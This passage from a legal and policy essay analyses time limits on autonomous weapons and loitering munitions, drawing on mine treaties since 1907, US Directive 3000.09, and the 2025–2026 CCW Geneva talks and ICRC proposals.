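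Several duties clearly do not end at activation, whichever reading is correct. The table sets out what they would require of a loitering munition.

| Duty | After activation | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Continues until the weapon has identified the specific object, in Sari's view | Sensors that detect the relevant feature |
| Keep information up to date | Continues during the attack as far as feasible, according to the ICRC | Surveillance of the area by the munition or another aircraft |
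| Cancel or suspend the attack | Arises when it becomes apparent that a strike would be unlawful | A link and an abort function |

National military manuals support a continuing duty to verify. The British manual requires staff to review target lists constantly and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that is no longer a target after the unit has moved. Sari notes that the Danish and Norwegian manuals also require reassessment until the attack, even for a target on an approved list. It would be odd to require less checking for a radar that nobody had found when the attack began than for a named building.

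Someone who uses a munition without a link could argue that no further precaution was feasible. William Boothby, whom Brehm cites, finds it unsatisfactory to call precautions impractical merely because no person takes part in the weapon's decisions. The ICRC also rejects this argument if the attacker could feasibly have reduced the risk to civilians by using a munition with a link.

If a reconnaissance crew in the invented case sees the lorry stop beside the clinic at 9.20, five minutes before the radar switches on, a user with a link to the munition has those five minutes, plus part of the dive, to call it off. A user who has given a 2.5-hour permission and has no link cannot act on the sighting before the permission ends at 10.30. For weapons that people cannot monitor and stop, the ICRC requires an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, and a backup that deactivates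 them once they no longer serve their military purpose. A mechanism set for 9.00 would have prevented this strike, but one set for 10.30 would have been too late.

The legal situation can also change while a munition is in the air. Brehm argues that people must be able to determine in time which rules govern the use of force and adapt to them. If a truce took effect at 10.00, a munition permitted to strike until 10.30 could destroy a radar during the truce, even though everyone who had authorised the launch wanted to keep the truce.

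A renewable permission would combine recall with automatic expiry. The munition could start with permission for 15 minutes, which an operator would have to renew over the link every 15 minutes. Covering 2.5 hours would take the original permission and nine renewals. If the link failed, the munition would stop attacking within 15 minutes, which is a long time near a village but may be acceptable over open sea. An enemy could jam the link, so commanders would lose some attacks. The operator would also need to reassess the area and the purpose of the mission before each renewal, because an operator who only presses a button is still relying on what somebody knew at 8.00.

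## Mines: treaty time limits since 1907

A mine can stay active in the ground for years, whereas a loitering munition has to come down after a few hours. The last human decision is usually to lay the mine. If a farmer steps on it ten years later, the command-to-effect delay is ten years, and the war may have ended long before. Since 1907 states have tried to shorten this delay by requiring mines to become harmless after a set time. In 1997 most of them decided that this was not enough for anti-personnel mines, the kind a person sets off, and agreed to ban them.

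The ICRC describes mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons because they detect a person or an object and explode without further human intervention. A mine that a soldier detonates by remote command does not count. Mines can do this without software. Article 36's *Target Profiles* (2019), a discussion paper by Richard Moyes, gives the example of an anti-personnel mine that explodes when a weight of more than 10 kg compresses a spring. The spring is the sensor, and the weight threshold is the target profile. For an anti-vehicle mine, the threshold might be 150 kg. Most two-year-olds are heavy enough to set off the anti-personnel mine, and any family car could set off the anti-vehicle mine.

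Moyes separates weapons that apply force to a "where and when", such as a shell aimed at a building, from weapons that apply it to a "what". He puts mines in the second group, although a soldier who lays one by hand knows where it will explode. The soldier doesn't know when it will explode or who will set it off.

### One hour at sea

The states that negotiated Hague Convention VIII in 1907 restricted contact mines at sea because they thought a ban was impossible, according to the preamble. The convention forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them.

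The hour begins when the crew gives up control of the mine, not when the mine enters the water. So a crew that stayed beside its mines and could still recover them could presumably keep them live all day. The rule also limits how far a live mine can drift once nobody controls it. At an assumed 3 km/h, a mine would drift 3 kilometres before becoming harmless, compared with 72 kilometres if it stayed live for a day.

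An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed. These rules depend on an event instead of a time limit, because after that event the weapon is no longer where somebody meant it to be. A drone that aborts when it loses sight of the chosen lorry would follow the same principle.

The convention's rules are much less strict for anchored mines that stay in place. States promise to "do their utmost" to make these mines harmless "within a limited time", but the convention doesn't specify how long. Once nobody is watching the mines, states must warn shipping as soon as military needs permit.

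According to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war, although it has influenced customary law on sea mines. One likely reason it has not applied is a clause that limits it to wars in which every belligerent is a party, so if one is not, the convention binds none of them. It also covers only contact mines, while many modern sea mines react to a ship's sound or magnetic field.

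### Thirty and 120 days on land

The main time limits for land mines are in the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), known as Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It entered into force in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection.

The protocol requires the mines its limits cover to have two mechanisms. Self-destruction blows the mine up automatically. Self-deactivation makes it inoperable when a part it needs, typically the battery, permanently runs out. This is a sensible back-up because a battery runs down even if the timer jams.

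No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days. If soldiers activate 1,000 mines, at least 900 must therefore have destroyed themselves by day 30. Up to 100 may remain, and by day 120 at most one of them may still work. If all 100 do remain, the back-up can fail in only one case in a hundred:

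0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001.

The other 99 no longer function as mines, but they still contain explosive. A clearance team cannot see whether a battery is dead, so it must treat all 100 as live. The limits also apply only to activated mines, which excludes any that failed to arm themselves on landing.

Which mines have to meet these limits depends on what sets them off and how soldiers lay them.

| Type of mine | Time limit under Amended Protocol II |
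|---|---|
| Anti-personnel, delivered by aircraft, artillery or rocket | 30 and 120 days |
| Anti-personnel, laid by hand in open country | 30 and 120 days |
| Anti-personnel, laid by hand in a marked, fenced and monitored area | None, but the force must clear the mines or hand the area over before leaving |
| Anti-vehicle, delivered by aircraft, artillery or rocket | No number of days; expiry only "to the extent feasible" |
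| Anti-vehicle, laid by hand | None |
| Anti-ship | Outside the protocol |

Soldiers who stay close by and keep civilians out may use mines that throw fragments in one direction for up to 72 hours without a fence or a self-destruct timer. States could delay applying the 30-day and 120-day limits to older stocks for up to nine years, until late 2007 at the latest.

Amended Protocol II thus allows either a timer or a guarded fence. The fence works only while the army guards it. If an enemy attack drives the army out, the protocol no longer requires it to guard or clear the area, and the mines it leaves behind may have no timer. Forces that capture the ground must restore the protection as far as feasible, but they may not know where the mines are. People are therefore most likely to lose control of long-lived mines during a retreat, when the army that laid them has the fewest duties under the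 protocol.

### Self-destructing mines in the field

American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Almost all were Gator mines, which aircraft drop in canisters containing both anti-tank and anti-personnel types. The timers ran for 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Pentagon claimed that 99.99 per cent of such mines destroy themselves as planned, and that the back-up, which drains the battery within 120 days, works more than 99.999 per cent of the time.

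| Out of 118,000 mines | Fail to self-destruct | Still work after 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| Most that the protocol's limits would allow | 11,800 | 118 |
| Expected from the Pentagon's rates | About 12 | About 1 at most |

After the war, a clearance contractor reported 1,977 dud mines in one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield. *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, compares this with the 12 duds expected from all the mines used in the war. It also cites government studies that found dud rates of 7 per cent and more for artillery-delivered mines.

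Aircraft dropped some of the 118,000 mines outside that sector, including on suspected Iraqi missile launchers. If all of them had fallen in the sector, 1,977 duds would be a failure rate of 1.7 per cent, so the actual rate there was probably higher, provided that the count is right. It would have exceeded the protocol's 10 per cent limit if fewer than 19,770 mines had fallen in the sector.

The Department of Defense rejected the findings and accused GAO of confusing landmines with other unexploded ordnance. GAO replied that the Pentagon had offered no data to refute the contractor's main message. Human Rights Watch reports that an officer named Connolly, who served in the Gulf with the 82nd Airborne Division, found miles of land beyond Kuwait City covered in unexploded scatterable mines, with no markings and no maps. His account suggests that the problem was real, but it doesn't give a failure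 rate. A count of duds also doesn't show how many could still go off if stepped on, because many of the batteries may have been dead.

Some American commanders avoided using mines where their own troops might have to advance. According to GAO, they worried about duds, and about units that did not always record or mark where the mines lay. A commander who doesn't know the expiry time, or can't rely on it, has to treat the ground as dangerous long after the mines should have expired.

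A self-destruct timer can hurt people even when it works. In March 2026, during the war against Iran, images from a village near Shiraz appeared to show American Gator anti-tank mines. Three weapons experts identified them for the research group Bellingcat, according to CBS News' *U.S. appears to drop anti-tank mines in Iranian village near Shiraz*. Iranian state television reported several deaths, and US Central Command declined to comment. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch warned that the timer could set off a mine hours or days after it landed, without anyone touching it. The explosion protects people who later cross a desert, but in a village it may kill someone who has not noticed the mine.

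### From time limits to a ban

Most states soon considered the 1996 limits too weak. In 1997 they negotiated the Mine Ban Convention, which took effect in 1999 and forbids its members to use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Its preamble, reprinted in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, refers to mines that "kill or maim hundreds of people every week", most of them civilians. The convention has no exemption for mines that destroy themselves.

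The ICRC explains that an overwhelming majority of states thought restrictions were not enough to deal with the indiscriminate effects of anti-personnel mines. The exceptions in Amended Protocol II, which let armies keep using long-lived mines behind fences and old stocks for years, help to explain this view. A ban is also easier to check, since an inspector who finds an anti-personnel mine in a depot does not have to test its timer and battery.

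Anti-vehicle mines stayed legal. When states later discussed stricter rules for them, the mines' "active life" was one of the two most controversial issues, according to a 2006 negotiating paper in the documents library of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

Armies value mines partly because they can stay live for a long time, which also makes them dangerous to civilians. A minefield can slow an attack or steer it onto another route without soldiers guarding every metre of ground. GAO's summary of American doctrine lists protecting troops, shaping the battlefield and reducing the number of forces needed as uses of mines. A timer reduces this benefit. To keep 1,000 mines live for a year, an army with 30-day mines would have to lay about 12,000. The time limit may be acceptable for protecting a flank during a short battle, but it is a heavy burden for a small country that wants to close a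 long border for years.

The United States never joined the convention, arguing that it still needed such mines in Korea. On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo that lifts the geographical limits and lets senior commanders decide when to use "non-persistent" mines (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). The policy implies that a mine is acceptable if it has an expiry time.

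Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the convention, citing the threat from Russia since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They gave notice between June and August 2025, and each withdrawal took effect six months later. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines and that Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Polish officials have raised the possibility of laying mines along Poland's borders. Even a state bound by Amended Protocol II could use mines without a timer in a fenced and guarded border strip.

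Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the convention does not let a state withdraw while it is fighting a war. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it would "suspend" the convention instead. The other members answered that the convention does not allow suspension. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Ukraine has since produced and used new anti-personnel mines, including types that drones deliver. Russia, which never joined, has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine.

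The evidence that mines would stop an invasion is weaker than the withdrawals suggest. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International, quoted in Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu*, said that nobody produced data during Poland's withdrawal showing that anti-personnel mines had held back Russian troops. GAO found no records of enemy losses or restricted movement from American mines in the 1991 Gulf War. But many records from that war were missing, and it would be hard to document an attack that a commander decided against because of a minefield.

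Lebanon, by contrast, joined the treaty in May 2026 while fighting continued on its territory, although its government had for years given the security situation as a reason for staying out, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Lebanon has experience of clearing mines and says it has never produced any, so it probably gave up less by joining than Finland would have by staying in.

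In November 2026 the convention had 162 members. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* lists China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States among the 35 states outside it. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest number since 2020. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the casualties whose status was known, and children made up half of those whose age was known. The ICRC still credits the convention with a vast long-term decrease in victims. The 2025 figures don't separate mines with timers from mines without, so they don't measure how much a timer helps.

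### While the mine is live

A reliable timer ends the danger even if nobody remembers where the mine is. Such timers would have saved many people who returned to their fields after a war. But until the timer runs out, a child can set off the mine just as a soldier can. The table shows how many people would come along the invented remote track, at an average of 0.1 an hour, while the mine is live.

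| Timer | Average number of arrivals | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.4 | 33% |
| 48 hours | 4.8 | 99% |
| 15 days | 36 | Practically certain |
| 30 days | 72 | Practically certain |

Only the shortest timer gives a good chance that nobody comes along the track before it runs out, although not everyone who comes will step on a mine, and people who know about the danger will stay away. The treaty limit of 30 days mainly protects people after the fighting has moved on, and anyone who passes in the first month depends on fences, warnings or luck.

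The ICRC applies the same reasoning to newer autonomous weapons. It wants some of them to have a self-destruction mechanism, which is also under discussion in the UN talks, but holds that this does not by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. The time limits in the mine treaties are of little use for these weapons, because a 30-day limit would not restrict a munition that can fly for only 2.5 hours.

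Mines also show that a soldier can understand a weapon without controlling its effects. A spring that triggers at 10 kg is far easier to predict than image-recognition software, but the soldier who lays the mine still cannot choose its victim, because almost everyone who can walk is heavy enough to set it off.

A weapon with better sensors can have a much narrower profile. A camera or radar might exclude a child, a tractor or a bus, which no pressure fuse can do reliably. Moyes points out that cruder profiles may need stricter limits on where a weapon operates, so a more selective weapon could in principle need less protection around it. However, a mine stays where it was laid, and an army can fence it and record its position. Nobody can fence the area under a munition that flies over 400 square kilometres. Its sensors would have to make up for the missing fence, including in situations its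 designers did not foresee.

States have already written one rule for weapons with such sensors. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives, but it exempts some that carry fewer than ten. Each explosive must be able to detect and engage a single "target object", and must have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. The ICRC notes that legal commentators take "object" to mean vehicles and equipment, not people. The exemption therefore requires a selective sensor, a small number of strikes and a target that is not a person, in addition to a timer. An anti-personnel mine with a perfect timer would meet the timer condition and, because it can explode only once, the limit on strikes, but not the other two.

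## Time limits in United States policy and in the United Nations talks

The mine treaties set time limits in hours and days. For weapons whose software selects targets, governments have so far written about time in more general terms. The two most developed texts are a directive of the US Department of Defense and a draft that states have worked on in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The directive is an order to the US armed forces, and US leaders can rewrite it at any time. The Geneva talks involve 128 states, but the draft is not binding on any of them.

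### The time clause in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012 to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The Federation of American Scientists reported that the directive counted degraded communications among the causes. The 2012 version required weapons to complete engagements in a timeframe consistent with what the commander and operators intended.

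The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps this requirement and adds a limit on place. Testing, training and doctrine must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with those intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. Michael Horowitz, Scharre's co-author on the 2015 paper about meaningful human control, was then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that he called the revision "not a major policy change" and pointed out that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

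The clause constrains the weapon much more than the commander. In the invented case of the loitering munition, the radar lorry parks beside a clinic and the munition dives at the lorry at 9.25. If the commander meant the munition to search until 10.30, the strike falls within the intended timeframe and area. The munition would violate the clause only if it were still attacking at, say, 11.00. Preventing that is worthwhile, because nobody controls a weapon that keeps attacking after its permitted time. But the clause does not help the commander decide whether 2.5 hours is too long. For that decision, the directive refers commanders to "appropriate care", the law of war and the rules of engagement.

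It is also unclear what has to happen within the timeframe. The directive distinguishes selecting a target from engaging it. If the engagement is only the munition's 30-second dive, the clause doesn't limit the hours of searching before it. Including the search seems closer to the clause's purpose, since a commander's worries about time will mostly be about the search.

The 2012 version had a separate rule for lost communications, which covered semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles. These weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected, and they were not to start selecting targets themselves if they lost their link. A jammed drone could therefore finish attacking a tank that the pilot had chosen, but could not search for another. The policy section of the 2023 version doesn't mention lost communications, so only the general clause applies. A weapon that has exceeded its limits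 and has no link cannot obtain an operator's input, so it must end the engagement. If it is still within its limits, the clause requires nothing. A munition with permission for 2.5 hours that loses its link after ten minutes could go on searching for another two hours and twenty minutes.

The directive does require "clear procedures" for operators to deactivate a weapon's functions. It also repeats one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which calls for the ability to deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. But the munition above the clinic behaves exactly as its designers intended, and only the radar's location has changed.

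The directive doesn't apply to mines, some of which have very long delays. Its strictest procedure requires three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the forces receive it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this procedure, as are operator-supervised defences that protect bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The Patriot batteries of 2003 would probably have qualified for one of these exemptions.

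### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defense secretary, 90 days to complete it and required annual reviews afterwards. The deadline was 3 September, the day before the Geneva group finished its work.

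A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty update could endanger American troops, allies and civilians. He wrote that the existing procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits, can be stopped and resist manipulation by an enemy. He was particularly worried about a revision that would shorten testing, and he asked what would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them.

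Gallego's concern about testing also applies to the time limit, because the clause depends on the confidence that tests provide. An update could therefore weaken the clause without changing its wording. A timer that has worked in a laboratory may fail when an enemy jams the satellite signal that gives the munition its time and position. The Pentagon had not released the new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, an agency report based on the *Washington Post*.

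### The Geneva draft of December 2025

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. Its 2023 mandate was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether that instrument would be binding. The group had already recommended limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation in its 2023 report, summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

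In den Bosch collected proposals in a draft that he revised as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems), requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase allows the amount of control to vary with the situation, which is sensible because a warship under missile attack and a drone over a town need different rules. The American directive has a similar phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", without the word "control". Neither phrase comes with a way to measure what is appropriate or a rule for who decides if the user and an outside observer disagree.

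The draft then lists measures that states should take. The table compares them with the directive.

| Matter | US directive, 2023 | Geneva draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Engagements end within the timeframe that commander and operators intend | Limits on duration, so that users can anticipate and control the effects |
| Area | The same test of intention | Limits on geographical scope, and a defined perimeter |
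| Targets | No limit in the general clause | Limits on target types, and military objects only |
| Number of engagements | No limit in the general clause | A limit on what the system may undertake autonomously |
| Ending the operation | The weapon ends the engagement or obtains an operator's input | Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation |
| Changes by the software | Not in the general clause | No significant change to mission parameters without a person |
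| Force | An order within the Department of Defense | "States should ensure" |

The draft goes further in substance. Its rule on mission parameters would prevent software from extending its own permission, for instance by following a lorry past the boundary or searching for another half hour because it had nearly found a match.

The directive is stricter than the Geneva draft about what happens once a limit is reached, because it requires the weapon itself to stop or request human input. In the Geneva draft, "and/or" allows a state to choose between a person who can switch the weapon off in time and a mechanism that does so automatically. A munition with no communications link and a six-hour self-destruct timer could satisfy that measure, although nobody could react to anything that happened in the meantime.

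### The text of 4 September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of Friday 4 September, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) confirmed. Two days later the text was still not public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Much of what outsiders know about the changes comes from delegates, campaigners and leaked documents.

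American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, with the cameras off and civil society observers outside the room, IANS reports. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and it covers international humanitarian law instead of international law as a whole. It still affirms that compliance requires human control and judgement, and still restricts systems that cannot comply.

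According to the *Post*, the two delegations also removed a provision that would have required people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The closest provision in the December draft is less strict. It calls for a human assessment of legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. A duty to review each target would have changed the nature of a weapon like the Harpy, because a person would have had to confirm every radar it found.

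It is unclear whether the limit on duration survived. Human Rights Watch doesn't list it among the deletions. At a preparatory meeting the following week, France named other missing elements, including limits on how far a system may modify its mission parameters. But Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, which could include the limit on duration. Their statements are in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial speech-recognition transcript. At the same meeting, in den Bosch said that the adopted elements still specify how people exercise control. He gave no details, so the limit may have survived in a shorter form.

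Several of the confirmed deletions weaken any time limit, whether or not the words about duration remain:

- A user needs a predictable weapon to foresee what it will do within two hours.
- Engineers have to build in an expiry timer or an abort function, so a rule that covers only use comes too late for a weapon without one.
- If no rule prevents the software from changing its mission parameters, the limit that a commander sets at 8.00 may not be the one that applies at 9.00.

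The agreed definition helps to show which weapons the elements cover. According to a second machine transcript from the United Nations, in den Bosch recorded the group's understanding of it before the adoption. The definition applies to a system based on what it can do, not what it was designed for. A "specific group of targets" means a group that the attackers have determined, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets, and the system determines which objects in that class to attack, the definition still covers the system. It therefore covers a drone set to attack any lorry in a square, even if the operator knows the square well.

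### "Should", "must" and Turkey's reading of both

The December draft prohibits the use of a weapon whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It only recommends limits on duration, area and the number of engagements, saying that states "should" impose them. A state that ignores one of these limits breaks no rule unless the same conduct also violates existing law. States "must" take the measures into account in design, development and use, but a state could meet that duty by considering a time limit and deciding against it.

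Turkey's statement shows why replacing "should" with "must" might not solve the problem. A few hours before the adoption, its delegate said that Turkey could join the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations. Turkey reads each "must" as referring to obligations that a state already has. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, and it does not accept that these formulations reflect customary law that would bind it anyway.

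On this reading, "should" only gives advice and "must" only restates existing obligations, so neither would oblige Turkey to put an expiry time on a weapon unless it was already bound to do so. Turkey also said that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The last point is reasonable by itself, since even careful users of a guided torpedo don't steer it all the way. However, a state that accepts neither constant supervision nor a binding limit on duration is free to authorize a weapon for a long period and then leave it unsupervised.

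Turkey said it did not want the group's work to become the basis for a treaty, which could make a time limit binding on the states that joined it. Turkey was unusually explicit, but its position was compatible with the group's mandate, which had left the legal nature of the elements open.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. It ended in the early hours of 21 November, having mandated the expert group to spend two years developing an instrument. The group will also make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference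 replaced the word "negotiate" with "develop" after some delegations objected to it.

Russia had given its reasons at the preparatory meeting in September. It said that existing humanitarian law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or bans. It expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm in some respects. It called human control important but wanted to leave the "specific forms and methods" to each state. On that view, an international time limit would interfere with a decision that belongs to each state.

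The American delegation put more emphasis on unfinished work, saying that the group needed time to clarify how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and when states should review modified systems. It proposed a mandate of several years, with more sessions, specialised subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. This argument has some merit, because lawyers still disagree about when an attack by such a weapon begins, and a time limit means little without a starting point. But negotiators could address the same question, and states could agree to count from activation without settling what "attack" means in every other rule.

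Participants in the November talks told the *Guardian* that Russia deliberately caused delays while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that several formal meetings were cancelled because of Russian objections about procedure.

Supporters of a treaty argued mainly that it was urgent. Austria said in September that another round of discussion would not resolve the issues three years of talks had left open, and warned of a "myriad of national approaches". Panama doubted the value of a group that repeated the last ten years of debate. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was willing to combine binding and political commitments. In November, according to RBC-Ukraine, a group of seven states including Austria, Brazil and Mexico pressed for a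 treaty within a year. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said states can agree on treaties in 15 months.

Counts of supporting states vary with what the states were supporting. In September Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, or 55 per cent of its members. Reports from November refer to nearly 100 or more than 100 states. According to the ICRC, 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee in October to negotiate an instrument, but some of them may have been content with a non-binding document. RBC-Ukraine lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that preferred a non-binding document, although France had said in September that the new mandate could be to negotiate.

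Since the CCW works by consensus, a single objection was enough to block a treaty mandate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument remained possible. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots warned that delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk", as quoted in News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The new mandate is a modest advance because it allows the experts to write the instrument itself, while the previous one only allowed them to formulate elements of it. But any of the 128 states can prevent agreement in 2028.

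### The ICRC's proposed limits

In its August *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC described the July version of the draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations and urged states not to weaken it. It particularly wanted to keep the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, the detailed measures for human control, and the requirements of predictability and reliability. In early September the experts removed the predictability and reliability requirements.

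It also proposed two additions. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and it fears that police forces and criminals would acquire these weapons. The second would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Earlier drafts had a similar restriction, but the July version did not.

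Both additions address time indirectly, by excluding the targets whose status changes fastest. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to ordinary service. Suppose such buses stop carrying troops at a constant rate, after an average of two hours. If a check finds a bus carrying troops, the chance that it has stopped doing so is 22 per cent after 30 minutes and 63 per cent after two hours.

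The additions do not protect people near a lawful target. The radar parked beside the clinic is military by nature, so the munition could attack it under both proposals. For that case, the ICRC relies on the limits on duration and area that its position paper calls for, but it does not propose a number of minutes or square kilometres.

### How long is too long

Under the directive, the length of a permission depends on the commander's intentions. Under the December draft, it depends on whether users can anticipate and control the effects, and under the ICRC's position, on whether they can make the legal judgements in advance. By either of the last two tests, 2.5 hours could be acceptable over an empty sea, while ten minutes could be too long in a village. These tests allow the limit to vary with the actual risk, but they leave users to judge their own compliance.

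There are good arguments for a general standard rather than a fixed time limit. No single limit can suit both the invented village street and the remote track, and one limit would affect different weapons very unevenly. If a treaty barred autonomous weapons from operating for more than an hour without new permission, most small attack drones would hardly be affected, because their batteries run out sooner. A munition like the Harpy would lose more than half its search time unless somebody could renew the permission. A ship's crew would have to renew permission for its automatic defences 24 times a day, which would be tedious but possible because the crew is on board. Some commanders would also treat the hour as an entitlement and stop asking who is in the street.

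One argument for numerical time limits is that they are easier to enforce. A state can almost always claim that it anticipated the effects of a strike, and outsiders rarely know enough to refute it. If the limit is one hour and the weapon's log shows a strike after two, the breach is much harder to dispute. A number also allows a junior legal adviser who thinks a permission lasts too long to cite a rule, instead of having to persuade a general that the context is unsuitable. The treaty limits on mines show that states can agree on figures, even if the figures are generous.

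Time limits on mines are easier to check, however, than limits set in software. A mine's battery inevitably runs down, while a technician may be able to change a software timer shortly before launch. An inspector who examines a software-timed munition in a depot learns only the timer's setting that day. Checking a numerical limit in software would therefore require tamper-resistant logs, and a state that had just used the weapon would have to let someone else read them.

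States could also set a limit on the risk and calculate the time limit from it. Suppose a rule required the chance that a civilian enters the danger area after the last check to stay below 1 per cent. With *r* arrivals an hour, permission could last at most −ln(0.99) ÷ *r* hours, or roughly 0.01 ÷ *r*.

| Place | Arrivals an hour | Longest permission |
|---|---|---|
| Village street | 6 | 6 seconds |
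| Remote track | 0.1 | 6 minutes |
| Empty stretch of sea | 0.001 | 10 hours |

The same rule produces three very different time limits, which answers the main objection to numerical limits. But the rule requires an estimate of *r*, which armies will seldom have in wartime, and a commander in a hurry can easily choose a low one. Legality also depends on whether the expected harm would be excessive, not on whether any civilian might arrive. Many governments would refuse to write an acceptable chance of endangering civilians into a treaty.

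A more workable approach would combine the general standard with a specific time limit for every mission. Before launch, the user would set an expiry time, record the reasons for it and the time of the last reliable information, and load the limit into the weapon so that the software cannot extend it. The treaty could set a short maximum for weapons that nobody can monitor or recall, because a wrong estimate does the most harm with these weapons. States could adopt shorter limits of their own.

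Russia would probably reject the fixed maximum, since it wants to leave the methods of control to states. It would find it harder to use that argument against the duty to choose and record a limit, because each state would still choose its own limit. This duty would require the United States to add a written figure to an intention that its commanders are already expected to have under the directive.
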